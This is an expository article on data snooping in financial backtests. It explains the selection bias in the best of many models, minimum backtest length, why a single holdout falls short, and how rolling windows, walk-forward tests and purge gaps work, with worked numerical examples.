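# Data snooping in backtests, and what rolling and overlapping out-of-sample windows can do about it

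## What a backtest is and how it can mislead

A backtest tries out a forecasting model or decision rule on past data, as if nobody yet knew the later data. Investment firms use backtests to choose trading rules, and economists use them to compare forecasting models. Backtests are appealing because they are fast, and twenty years of forecasts may take only an afternoon. But whoever runs the test can repeat it with many different models and keep the best score. Part of that score is luck, which does not carry over to new data. Econometricians call this problem data snooping.

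### The parts of a backtest

In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, Halbert White (2000) tried to forecast the next day's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, using daily prices from March 1988 to May 1994. Each model was a linear regression with a constant and three predictors from a list of 29, such as the previous day's return or the gap between a short and a long moving average of prices. He used every possible trio, which gave 3,654 models. The benchmark, the simple forecast each model had to beat, contained only a constant, so each day it predicted roughly the average of past returns. That is a sensible forecast if past prices don't help predict future ones.

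White fitted each model on the first 803 days and forecast the next day, then added that day to the data and refitted, continuing this way for 758 days. The training window is the period used to fit a model, and the test window is the later period used to score it. White used an expanding training window, which keeps its starting date and grows as days are added. A rolling window keeps a fixed length by dropping its oldest day whenever a new one is added.

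The score comes from comparing squared errors period by period:

loss difference = (actual return − benchmark's forecast)² − (actual return − model's forecast)²

Positive values favour the model. (For trading rules, White replaces the squared errors with returns, and subtracts the benchmark strategy's return from the rule's.) The best of the 3,654 models had a root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, of 0.6373 percent a day, compared with 0.6410 percent for the benchmark. Nobody can judge from those two numbers whether the best model had any forecasting ability, because among so many models some were bound to do well by accident.

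Suppose a backtest has 240 months of data, with the first 60 kept for initial fitting and the last 180 for testing. With a 60-month rolling window, the forecast for month 61 uses months 1 to 60, the forecast for month 62 uses months 2 to 61, and the forecast for month 240 uses months 180 to 239. An expanding window would use months 1 to 239 for that last forecast. Either method produces 180 monthly loss differences. Fitting on past data, scoring on the next period and then moving forward is called a walk-forward test.

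Data that a researcher uses to fit or choose a model are in-sample, and all other data are out-of-sample. Suppose a researcher runs a walk-forward test of 3,654 models on months 61 to 240 and keeps the winner. Each forecast came from a model fitted only to earlier data, but the researcher used all 180 months to choose the winner, so those months are in-sample for it. One common precaution is a holdout, a stretch of data set aside for a final test. The researcher could do all the fitting and choosing on months 1 to 180 and only then test the winner on the last 60.

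### Sharpe ratios and p-values

Backtests of trading rules usually report a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual annual form, which multiplies this ratio by the square root of the number of returns per year. A rule that earns 0.45 percent a month above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 3 percent, has a monthly ratio of 0.15 and an annual one of about 0.52.

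That figure is a noisy estimate. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the estimated annual ratio of a rule with no merit scatters around zero with a standard deviation of roughly one over the square root of the number of years. Over the 180 test months, or 15 years, that is about 0.26. A ratio of 0.52 is therefore two standard deviations above zero, and a useless rule would do that well about 2 percent of the time. This 2 percent is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the rule had no advantage. It is not the probability that the rule is useless, and it is valid only if the researcher chose this one rule before looking at the data.

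An average can also hide which months produced the result. If 170 of the 180 loss differences are slightly negative and the other ten, from a financial crisis, are hugely positive, the average may still favour the model. Those ten months are then a dominant period, a stretch of time without which the overall result would vanish or reverse.

### Data snooping

White defines data snooping as using a given set of data more than once for inference or model selection, and illustrates it with the newsletter scam. A swindler sends a free stock market newsletter to a large number of people. Half of the copies predict that the market will rise next week, and half that it will fall. The following week, the swindler writes only to the people who got the correct prediction, and again predicts a rise to half of them and a fall to the other half. A swindler who starts with 10,240 names will have ten left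 after ten weeks. Those ten people have each seen ten correct predictions in a row and may well pay for the eleventh. The record they have seen is genuine, but they don't know how many letters went out.

A researcher who tests many useless models is likely to find one that looks good by chance. Someone who accepts any p-value below 5 percent runs a 5 percent risk of a false discovery on one useless model. With twenty useless models and independent tests, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate. Controlling it is stricter than controlling how often errors occur on average. White preferred the stricter standard because the aim was to choose the apparently best model and use it, and a single false discovery can be enough to make that choice wrong.

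Time series are especially exposed to data snooping because there is usually only one history. A medical researcher who doubts a finding can recruit new patients, but an economist with the 240-month record gets only twelve new observations a year and meanwhile reuses the old ones, as does everybody else in the field. Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, argue that the bias should grow with the number of published studies on a data set, and that stock prices are perhaps the most studied numbers in economics. The bias can arise without dishonesty, because a researcher who tests only one model may have picked it after earlier papers found something promising in the same prices. The problem is therefore harder to correct than the newsletter scam suggests, since the relevant number of tries includes other people's, and there may be no list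 of them.

Lo and MacKinlay, drawing on the statistician David Aldous, explain that for any test fixed in advance, theory gives the distribution of results that chance alone would produce. That distribution no longer applies if the researcher uses the data to choose the test. In their extreme case, a researcher estimates the abnormal return of many shares and then runs an ordinary significance test on the largest estimate, as if it were the only one.

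### Four faults that look alike

Any of several faults can make a model do well in a backtest and badly afterwards. People often call all of them "overfitting", but they need different remedies.

**Overfitting a model's parameters** can happen even when a researcher tries only one model. A regression with 30 coefficients and a 60-month training window will fit chance features of those 60 months. Bailey and colleagues describe this as a model targeting particular observations rather than a general structure. Its forecasts for the following months will tend to be poor, so an out-of-sample test has a good chance of revealing the overfitting.

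**Selecting among many specifications** is data snooping in the strict sense. A specification is one complete version of a model, including its inputs, form, settings and training window. Bailey and colleagues give the example of a popular trading rule that holds a share whenever its average price over the last m days exceeds its average over the last n days, with m smaller than n. Even with only two settings, the rule can be overfit. If both settings can run up to 200 days, there are 19,900 versions, and one of them will look very good on past data. Bailey and colleagues confusingly call this "backtest overfitting". They point out that a holdout alone does not solve the problem, because it takes no account of how many models the researcher tried. The expected inflation in backtested performance depends on that number.

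**Look-ahead leakage** occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, its inputs or its designer. Ordinary preprocessing can cause it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns against normalising or smoothing a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. On the 240-month record, subtracting the 240-month average would put information about month 200 into the forecast for month 61. Leakage can also come from a related series that contains information about the future of the one under test. Agencies revise official statistics, so a backtest should use the figures available at the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, separates leakage through inputs from leakage through a model's weights, which occurs when a language model's training data included the outcomes. Cleaning the inputs is then not enough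 to prevent leakage.

Leakage through the strategy's designer is the hardest kind to rule out. A researcher who remembers a crash can build a rule that avoids it, and a holdout is a weak test if that researcher has already seen the whole record. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for avoiding this problem by presenting a strategy at a conference and announcing that they would publish its results six months later, on data that did not yet exist.

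**A change in the world after the test** can ruin a model whose backtest was sound. The relation the model relied on might hold for 240 months and then stop, and no way of splitting the old data can rule this out.

Exchange-rate forecasts illustrate two of these faults, look-ahead information and a changing world. In *Exchange rate models of the seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) forecast the dollar against the pound, the mark and the yen one to twelve months ahead, using rolling regressions to re-estimate each model every period. A companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), reports that a random walk, which in its simplest form predicts no change in the rate, did as well as any estimated model. As Rogoff later explained, the forecasts deliberately used the actual later values of the explanatory variables. This look-ahead information should have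 made the models appear more accurate, so their failure to beat the random walk is more convincing. Meese and Rogoff also thought that any serial correlation that in-sample tests found in exchange rates was likely to be unstable over time, which is the problem of a changing world.

*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) adds a fifth way a backtest can mislead, which is through the software that runs it. The same strategy can produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, and no correction for the number of models tried will detect that.

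### Three kinds of overlap

The word "overlapping" also has several meanings. Training windows overlap when they share data. In the 240-month record, the 60-month windows used to forecast months 61 and 62 share 59 months. The two fitted models will be nearly the same, but each forecast is still tested against a different month.

Overlapping test windows share some of the same dates. Suppose a researcher scores a model over 36-month test windows and starts a new one every month. The 180 test months contain 145 such windows, from months 61–96 to months 205–240, but at most five could fit without overlapping. Neighbouring windows share 35 months and will have nearly equal scores, so 145 good scores are much weaker evidence than 145 good scores from independent windows would be. The effective number of windows is the number of independent windows that would give an average score as precise as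 the one from the overlapping windows.

Outcomes can overlap even when nobody groups the forecasts into windows. A forecast of the return over the next twelve months, made at the end of month 60, covers months 61 to 72, and one made a month later covers months 62 to 73, so a shock in month 65 affects both outcomes. Meese and Rogoff had this problem at their longer horizons, and their follow-up paper, *Was it Real?*, introduced a test that remains valid for overlapping long-horizon forecasts.

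Long outcomes also create a leak between training and test data. At the end of month 60, nobody knows the twelve-month return that began in month 56, because it runs through month 67. A careful researcher therefore ends the training set with the example whose outcome covers months 49 to 60 and drops the eleven that start in months 50 to 60, a stretch called a purge gap.

### Where the ideas came from

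White traces the concern about data snooping back to Cowles (1933), *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*. Alfred Cowles followed 24 financial publications from January 1928 to June 1932 and compared them with 24 imaginary records that made random moves at random intervals. The best random records matched even the largest gains among the forecasters, according to a passage reprinted on the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor. Comparing the best of each group was the important step, because both were picked from the same number of records. In *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, Dimand and Veloce relay the criticism that Cowles did not adjust returns for risk when he judged one well-known forecaster. They also note that in 1944 Cowles accepted one forecaster's long success as more than chance.

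In *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, Edward Leamer recalls that as a graduate student at Michigan in the late 1960s, he watched the faculty search for a workable model of the economy in the basement and then, on the top floor, teach a statistical theory that assumed the model was known beforehand. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), he wrote that applied researchers fit "many, perhaps thousands, of statistical models" and report the ones they find pleasing, after which the textbook guarantees no longer hold. Lo and MacKinlay (1990) measured the resulting bias in tests of asset pricing.

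Chronological testing developed partly separately from this work. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Robert Pardo, in books of 1992 and 2008, with pioneering walk-forward analysis for trading rules, and adds that early versions lacked the statistical rigour that modern multiple-testing standards require. In forecasting research, Tashman (2000) compared the designs then in use. For a single time series, the paper recommended moving the forecast date forward, re-estimating the model each time and using several test periods. Few forecasting programs of the time did this adequately.

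## Theory: why the best of many models looks better than it is

If a researcher picks one model in advance, good luck and bad luck are about equally likely, and its backtest score is right on average. If the researcher tries many models, the highest score is too high on average, by an amount that depends on the number of models and how noisy each score is.

### The expected maximum

Suppose a researcher tries N trading rules and all of them are worthless. Each rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, so its estimated ratio is pure noise. Assume that the noise is normally distributed, that it is equally large for every rule, and that one rule's luck has nothing to do with another's. If we measure each score in standard errors (the standard error is the standard deviation of the noise), every score is a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the winner's score is the largest of N draws.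 Bailey and colleagues approximate its expected value as

E[max] ≈ (1 − g) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and g is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the level that 99 percent of draws fall below.

The formula comes from extreme-value theory. The chance that all N draws fall below x is Φ(x) raised to the power N. For large N, the largest draw, once shifted and rescaled, follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a mean of g. The shift is a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. The scale is b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) − a. The expected maximum is therefore a + gb, which rearranges to the formula above. The formula gives slightly too high a value when N is small (1.57 for ten draws, when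 the exact answer is 1.54), and it fails for a single draw, where the right answer is zero.

For 100 worthless rules, the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.53 standard errors. With five years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√5, or 0.45, so the best rule's measured Sharpe ratio will average about 1.13. An investor who saw only that rule would calculate a p-value of about 0.6 percent.

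Harvey's (2015) slides illustrate this with 200 random series, each with an average return of zero and a volatility of 15 percent. The best series has a Sharpe ratio of about 1 and lies 2.91 standard errors above zero, compared with the 2.77 that the formula gives for 200 draws.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best score, in standard errors | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 |
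|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

The expected maximum never exceeds √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. Going from one rule to ten adds about 1.6 standard errors, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. The first few trials therefore cause much of the inflation, and overfitting a backtest takes little computing power. Bailey and colleagues point out that a rule with just seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions. If those versions were independent and worthless, the best of them would have an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

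More years of data help, but also slowly. Using twenty years instead of five would halve the winner's expected Sharpe ratio in the 100-rule example, from 1.13 to 0.57. Switching from monthly to daily returns wouldn't help, because the standard error of a worthless rule's annual ratio depends on the number of years, not the number of returns per year.

### Minimum backtest length

Bailey and colleagues also turn the formula around, to ask how many years of data a researcher needs. With y years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio among N worthless rules is E[max]/√y. Setting this equal to a target ratio and solving for y gives

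minimum backtest length ≈ (E[max] / target ratio)²

For 45 rules, the two levels in the formula are 2.01 and 2.40, which makes E[max] 2.24. At a target ratio of 1, the minimum length is 2.24², or five years. A 46th rule would push it just past five years. With two years of data, the limit is seven rules. Bailey and colleagues offer a simpler approximation, 2 ln N divided by the squared target, but it is quite a loose upper bound. For 45 rules it gives 7.6 years instead of five, and a researcher with five years of data who relied on it would stop after 12 rules.

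Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. Each worthless rule has a 1.3 percent chance of reaching 1 in five years, so the chance that at least one of 45 does so is about 44 percent. The minimum length still gives little protection, because a researcher who respects it can face that 44 percent chance. Lowering the chance to 5 percent would take about 9.3 years of data. Bailey and colleagues do say that the minimum length is necessary but not sufficient.

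The minimum track record length has a similar name to this measure, but it concerns the evidence for a single strategy. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) notes that it does not depend on the number of trials, so it offers no protection against the bias from searching over many strategies.

### Correlated specifications count as fewer trials

The trials in a search are rarely independent. A rule that compares 50-day and 200-day average prices will hold the same shares on almost the same days as one that compares 51-day and 200-day averages. If one was lucky, the other was too, so trying both hardly raises the researcher's chance of a lucky result.

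The effect is easy to calculate when every pair of scores has the same correlation r, which Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, considers a fairly accurate model for much quantitative work. Each score is then √r times a piece of luck that all the rules share, plus √(1 − r) times a piece of the rule's own. The shared luck moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which rule wins, and it averages zero. Only the rules' own luck inflates the winner, so the expected maximum shrinks to √(1 − r) × E[max]. With 100 rules and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.53 standard errors to 1.79, about what 16 independent rules would produce. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.13, about what five independent rules would produce, and at a correlation of 1 the selection bias disappears.

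Correcting for the number of trials does not remove luck that all the rules share. If all 100 rules bet on rising share prices and the test period was a boom, they will all look good.

An experiment by Bailey and colleagues gives a sense of how far the raw count can mislead. They generated 1,000 daily prices at random, about four years' worth, and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules. Each rule took a position on a fixed business day, held it for a fixed number of days and got out early if losses passed a limit. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. With 8,800 independent rules, the formula would predict about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is closer to what 100 independent rules would give, which makes sense, since many of the 8,800 differed from a neighbour by a single day. (This is one random series, so an equivalent number of 30 or 300 would not be surprising either.)

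In practice the researcher has to estimate the equivalent number. Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds a few uncorrelated patterns that account for most of the variation among the trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* uses a related method on the settings of the rules it searched. Such estimates are rough, but the formula's result changes slowly when N is large, so confusing 500 trials with 1,000 matters much less than confusing one with ten. White's Reality Check doesn't need the count because it resamples the models' results together.

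### Unrecorded trials and other people's trials

In the formula, N should count every trial that influenced the choice of the winner, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Suppose a researcher tries 100 rules on five years of data, forgets 90 of them and reports the winner as the best of ten. A reader would allow for a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 from luck alone, when the right allowance is 1.13. Bailey and colleagues complain that published backtests almost never report N, which makes it impossible to judge the risk of overfitting. They see the same effect when large fund companies close their worst funds, since investors then see only the survivors' records.

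A complete log of trials makes the correction possible. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested its strategies on 139 days of data after 545 logged trials, which gives an expected best Sharpe ratio from luck alone of 0.26 per day, or more than 4 in annual terms. None of the strategies came close to that. The threshold is probably too high, because the calculation treats all 545 trials as independent, but even a much smaller count would leave it high because the test is so short. For automated searches, *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) keeps the log complete by running every rule an AI agent proposes through a single evaluation program. However, rules that build on earlier ones, as in *MadEvolve* (2026), are not independent trials.

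No log can cover what other researchers have tried. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) cites at least 316 factors, which are characteristics that researchers have tested to explain why some shares earn more than others, and adds that thousands more may have gone unreported. If all 316 were worthless and independent, we would still expect the best to score 2.9 standard errors above zero, well above the usual threshold of about 2. For a researcher who takes that factor from the literature and tests it again on the same history, N is at least 316.

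Someone else's failed backtest does no harm if it didn't influence which rule the researcher picked. Harvey and Liu accept that the ordinary p-value may make sense when economic theory led directly to the test. But researchers rarely know where their ideas came from, and experience makes this worse. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, a textbook chapter, observes that only an expert can produce a flawless backtest, and that an expert will have run a great many backtests over the years.

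### Why one holdout does not cure the problem

An independent holdout screens out many lucky models, because luck in the development data doesn't carry over to it, but some can still pass when a researcher tests many models. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 worthless models at the 5 percent level on development data. On average 50 pass. The researcher then tests those 50 on an independent holdout, again at the 5 percent level, and on average 2.5 pass. Each model has a 0.25 percent chance of passing both tests, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 92 percent.

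Even if a few of the 1,000 models were good, the survivors would not be trustworthy. If ten have real merit, and each of those has an even chance of passing each test, about 2.5 good models will survive both stages, along with about 2.5 worthless ones. The researcher can't tell which are which. Ranking the survivors by their holdout scores repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because the best of 50 worthless models has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 on a five-year holdout.

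If the researcher instead tests only one model on the holdout, a worthless model has a 5 percent chance of passing and an expected score of zero, whether it was chosen from ten models or ten million. Bailey and colleagues' general objection that a holdout ignores the number of trials is therefore too broad, because what matters for the holdout is the number of models tested on it.

But a clean holdout with a single finalist is hard to arrange. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that with public data the researcher has quite likely used the holdout period already, and that a holdout uses up a lot of data, often the most recent and relevant part. Splitting the data may leave too little for either choosing a rule or testing it. On a five-year holdout, a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 30 percent chance of passing a one-sided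 5 percent test.

Harvey and Liu illustrate the trade-off with an invented example of 100 strategies and 1,000 observations. If the researcher splits the data in half, ten strategies look promising in the first half, and two of them work in the second. Perhaps three good strategies were never tested on the second half because they had bad luck in the first. With a 90–10 split, 15 strategies look promising, including two of the three that the even split missed, but only 100 observations remain to separate the good strategies from the bad.

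A researcher who has spent months on a finalist will probably revise it and try again if it fails on the holdout. If each revision were a new worthless model with a 5 percent chance of passing, ten attempts would give a 40 percent chance of at least one pass, and 14 attempts would give slightly more than half. Small revisions have correlated scores, which makes a lucky pass less likely. A far more serious problem is that the researcher has now seen why the model failed. If it lost money in three particular months, a new filter that keeps it out of the market in similar months will improve the holdout score whether or not the filter has any value later. The holdout has then become development data, and the 5 percent figure no longer applies. *The Dangers of Backtesting* lists a rule from Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz that "iterated out of sample is not out of sample". Harvey and Liu add that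 outsiders can hardly tell a model that passed at the first attempt from one that passed at the tenth.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that scores are independent, normally distributed and equally noisy, and the examples so far have mostly assumed that every model is worthless. Correlation usually makes the inflation smaller, as shown above. If the other assumptions fail, the inflation can be larger or smaller.

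**Real differences in merit** make the formula too harsh a correction. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 100 independent rules average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With five years of data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the observed ratios have a standard deviation of about 0.67 and the best will be about 1.70. If merit is normally distributed, the true ratio of that best rule is on average 56 percent of the observed one, or 0.94. The formula subtracts the 1.13 that luck would produce among worthless rules, which leaves only 0.57.

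Pav compared this kind of subtraction with the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the best score towards the average of all the scores, and pulls harder when the spread of scores is close to what noise alone would produce. In simulations with independent returns, the rank correlation with the winners' true merit was 0.57 for James–Stein estimates, 0.45 for subtracting the expected maximum, and 0.15 for the raw winning score. When the correlation between returns was above 0.75, the raw score did best, as one would expect if there is little selection bias left to remove. Pav cautions that the simulations covered only a handful of configurations, which may not resemble real searches.

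Ranking models by backtested performance favours those with the least data, because their results are the noisiest. Suppose 50 worthless rules have two years of data and another 50 have twenty. On average, the highest backtested Sharpe ratio will be about 1.6 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A researcher who ranks all 100 will nearly always pick a rule with a short record.

**Non-normal returns** matter more for the best of many Sharpe ratios than for a single one. A Sharpe ratio averages many returns, so its estimate tends towards a normal distribution as the record grows, but the maximum depends on the extreme tail, where the normal approximation is worst. Harvey and Liu warn about strategies that behave like selling options, with steady small gains and an occasional very large loss. If the large loss comes once a decade on average, about 60 percent of five-year records will not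 contain one, and a search will rank those records at the top. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adjusts for both non-normal returns and the number of trials.

Dependence between returns over time changes the amount of information in a record. When good months tend to follow good months, the usual annual Sharpe ratio is too high. In an example from Harvey and Liu, correcting for a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive monthly returns lowers an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over 120 months to 0.91.

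Dependence can also affect how the winner performs afterwards. In simulations by Bailey and colleagues, the best of many random series earned about zero on average in the later data when the series had no memory. They then gave the series a tendency to return to a long-run level, so that cumulative gains above that level shrank by half in about 138 steps. The winners then tended to lose money, because the search had picked the series with the largest gains, and those gains shrank. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a good backtest can be a sign of future losses. This holds only if a strategy's profits actually reverse in this way, which a simulation cannot establish.

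## Theory: what rolling windows and chronological order protect against

A walk-forward test is a strong defence against training on the future, but a much weaker one against data snooping.

### The walk-forward algorithm

Suppose a researcher with the 240-month record wants to choose one setting of a model, such as the number of months in a moving average. A walk-forward test with 60-month training windows and 12-month test windows goes like this:

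1. Fix the window lengths and list the settings to compare, before looking at any scores.
2. Fit the model with each setting on months 1 to 48 and score each version on months 49 to 60, the validation window.
3. Keep the setting with the best validation score, refit the model on all of months 1 to 60, and freeze it.
4. Forecast months 61 to 72 with the frozen model and record the loss differences.
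5. Move every window forward by a chosen step and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the data run out.
6. Average the loss differences from all the test windows.

With a step of 12 months, the second round trains on months 13 to 72 and tests on months 73 to 84. The last round tests on months 229 to 240, which makes 15 non-overlapping test windows. With a step of one month, there are 169 test windows, and every month from 72 to 229 appears in 12 of them. Both designs test on the same 180 months.

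Steps 2 and 3 nest the choice of setting inside each training window, so months 61 to 72 play no part in choosing the setting used to forecast them. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) uses a similar protocol, with separate data for fitting, for choosing settings and for measuring performance. A different setting may win in each round, so the final score measures the whole procedure of choosing, refitting and forecasting. *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity* (2026) chooses even the window lengths this way, and plots how often each value wins. If the winner keeps changing, the settings may hardly matter, or the market may be changing.

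### Fixed, expanding and rolling training windows

The researcher also has to decide how much past data to use when fitting each model. With a fixed window, the researcher fits the model once, on months 1 to 60, and uses it for all 180 forecasts. With an expanding or rolling window, the researcher refits it as new months arrive.

More data reduce estimation error, but old data may not reflect current conditions. Suppose the model only has to estimate an average monthly return, and that returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around this average. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error, in percentage points, of the estimate used to forecast month 240.

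| Training window | Months used | Error if the true average never changes | Error if it rises by 1 point after month 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1–60 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| Expanding | 1–239 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Rolling | 180–239 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If nothing changes, the expanding window has half the error of the rolling window. After the rise, three quarters of its data are out of date. In this example, the rolling window is more accurate if the average shifts by more than about 0.45 points, and less accurate if the shift is smaller. The timing also favors the rolling window, because by month 240 it holds only new data. For the forecast of month 190, 50 of its 60 months would still be old. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes the same lag in its simulations, where rolling windows mix old and new data for about one window length after each break.

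Shortening the window reduces the lag but adds noise, because the variance of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the window length. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) illustrates this by tracking a changing relation in a simulated economy. Estimates from 40-period windows were erratic, those from 160-period windows were smooth but lagged, and those from 80-period windows were the least bad of the three.

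The best window length depends on the series. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) tried rolling windows of 60 to 360 months on monthly inflation and found that 120 to 240 months worked best. For a volatility series, the length hardly mattered once the window held 250 observations, and an expanding window did about as well. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), choosing the length from the data lost almost no accuracy under stable conditions and could cut forecast errors by 28 percent or more when there were breaks or gradual changes.

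Comparing expanding and rolling windows on one history supports only limited conclusions. *Continuous Timing Signals for Growth-Defensive Style Allocation* (2026) tested a strategy on data from 2018 to 2026 and got a Sharpe ratio of 0.96 with expanding windows and 0.93 with rolling ones. The paper suggests that the rolling window was more sensitive to noisy recent data, but a gap of 0.03 over eight years is too small to need an explanation. The second scheme is more useful as a check on the first. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) repeated its rolling-window forecasts with an expanding window and reached the same conclusions for the years before COVID-19, with minor differences afterwards.

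### Purge gaps

A purge gap removes training examples whose outcomes run past the forecast date. Suppose the 240-month record runs from January 2001 to December 2020 and the model forecasts six-month returns. For a forecast of January to June 2006, made at the end of December 2005, the researcher has to drop the five month-end examples from July to November 2005, because their outcomes run into 2006.

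If the researcher kept them, the November example would do the most damage. Its outcome covers December 2005 to May 2006, which includes five of the six months the model is supposed to forecast. A flexible model could score well by repeating the outcome of the most recent example.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured this effect on pure noise. Each outcome was the sum of the next 20 random returns, and the model predicted it by copying the outcome of the most similar training example. The true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero. With no gap, the measured correlation was 0.34. It fell to 0.07 when Li excluded training examples within four periods of the test date, to 0.01 at ten periods, and to about zero at 14. (Li's training data lay on both sides of the test date, unlike in a walk-forward test, but outcomes that share returns cause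 the leak in both cases.)

The gap has to move forward with the training window. *KellyBoost* (2026) refits its model every 21 trading days, using only examples whose outcomes are fully known on that day. A nested test also needs a gap between the data for fitting and the validation window. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, put gaps in both places when they tested whether news improves forecasts of share price volatility. These gaps can use up much of a short training window. At their longest forecast horizon, 22 trading days, they had only 41 observations for fitting in the first round of choosing settings.

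Some researchers leave a longer gap between training and test data than the outcomes require. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) adds up 60 trading days for the longest look-back of its inputs, 20 for the forecast horizon and about seven to confirm that an event has begun. The total is 87 days, which the paper extends to 140 to be safe. Only the 20 days and the seven concern facts that nobody could have known on the forecast date. The rest of the gap makes the training and test data more nearly independent, but it also discards recent data that a real forecaster would have used.

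A purge gap does not help if the researcher measures the outcome over the wrong dates. *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026) describes such a bug in an earlier walk-forward test. The code computed the "realized" outcome from a window that ended near the forecast date instead of one that started after that date. A naive forecast that carried the past forward then looked decisively better than a real forecasting model, but the conclusion reversed when the researchers corrected the dates.

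### Overlapping test windows in a real study

Many walk-forward tests avoid overlapping test windows by making the step as long as the test window. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), for example, trains on 504 trading days, tests on the next 126 and then moves forward by 126.

Sheppert (2026), in *The GT-Score*, tested three standard trading rules on daily prices of 50 large American companies from 2010 to 2024. In each round, Sheppert tuned the rules on four years of data, skipped 30 days, and tested them on the next two years, then moved the windows forward by one year. This produced nine test windows, from 2014–2016 to 2022–2024. Each window shares about a year with the next, so at most five of the nine can be chosen so that none overlap.

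Sheppert tested whether a new formula for choosing settings, the GT-Score, works better than choosing by profit or by two common risk-adjusted measures. Averaged over all nine windows, the GT-Score's test return was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the average of the three alternatives. But if we keep only every other window, so that none overlap, the average difference is −0.5 points for the five windows that start in even years and +1.3 for the four that start in odd years. Because the sign depends on whether testing starts in an even or an odd year, the nine windows provide very little evidence about which formula earns more.

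The study's main claim concerns a different measure, the test return divided by the training return, which was about twice as high for the GT-Score. Most of that improvement came from lower training returns, which were about half as large as with the other formulas, while test returns were about the same. A smaller drop from training to testing is a sign of less overfitting, but it did not make the chosen rules more profitable. Sheppert also warns that the reported p-values are not corrected for data snooping.

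### The case for walk-forward testing

Users value walk-forward tests mainly because they imitate real use. An investment firm refits its models as data arrive, and a walk-forward test includes that refitting and any instability it causes. The textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data* gives an example in which a portfolio designed to maximise estimated return had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 when it was designed once and tested on later data, but 0.54 in a walk-forward test that redesigned it every day. The two tests may have covered different dates, since an equally weighted portfolio, which needs no estimates, earned 49 percent a year in the first and 33 percent in the second. But that portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell only from 1.18 to 1.10, so the dates probably explain just a small part of the first portfolio's drop.

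Chronological order also keeps later data out of the fitting, which ordinary cross-validation does not, but it limits how much of the record can be tested. Li proves that if training always comes before testing, the share of the record in the smallest training window and the share covered by tests can't add up to more than 100 percent. On the 240-month record, a first training window of 60 months takes 25 percent and leaves at most 75 percent for testing. An expanding walk-forward test reaches this limit.

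The backtest therefore tests models trained on less data than the final model will have. In the 15-round design, an expanding window averages 144 months and a rolling one stays at 60, but the firm may train its final model on all 240. If more data help, the backtest will understate the final model's performance. It will also tend to favour simple models, because complex ones usually gain more from extra data. However, Li's argument assumes a stable world. If old data have become misleading, training on them may not improve the final model.

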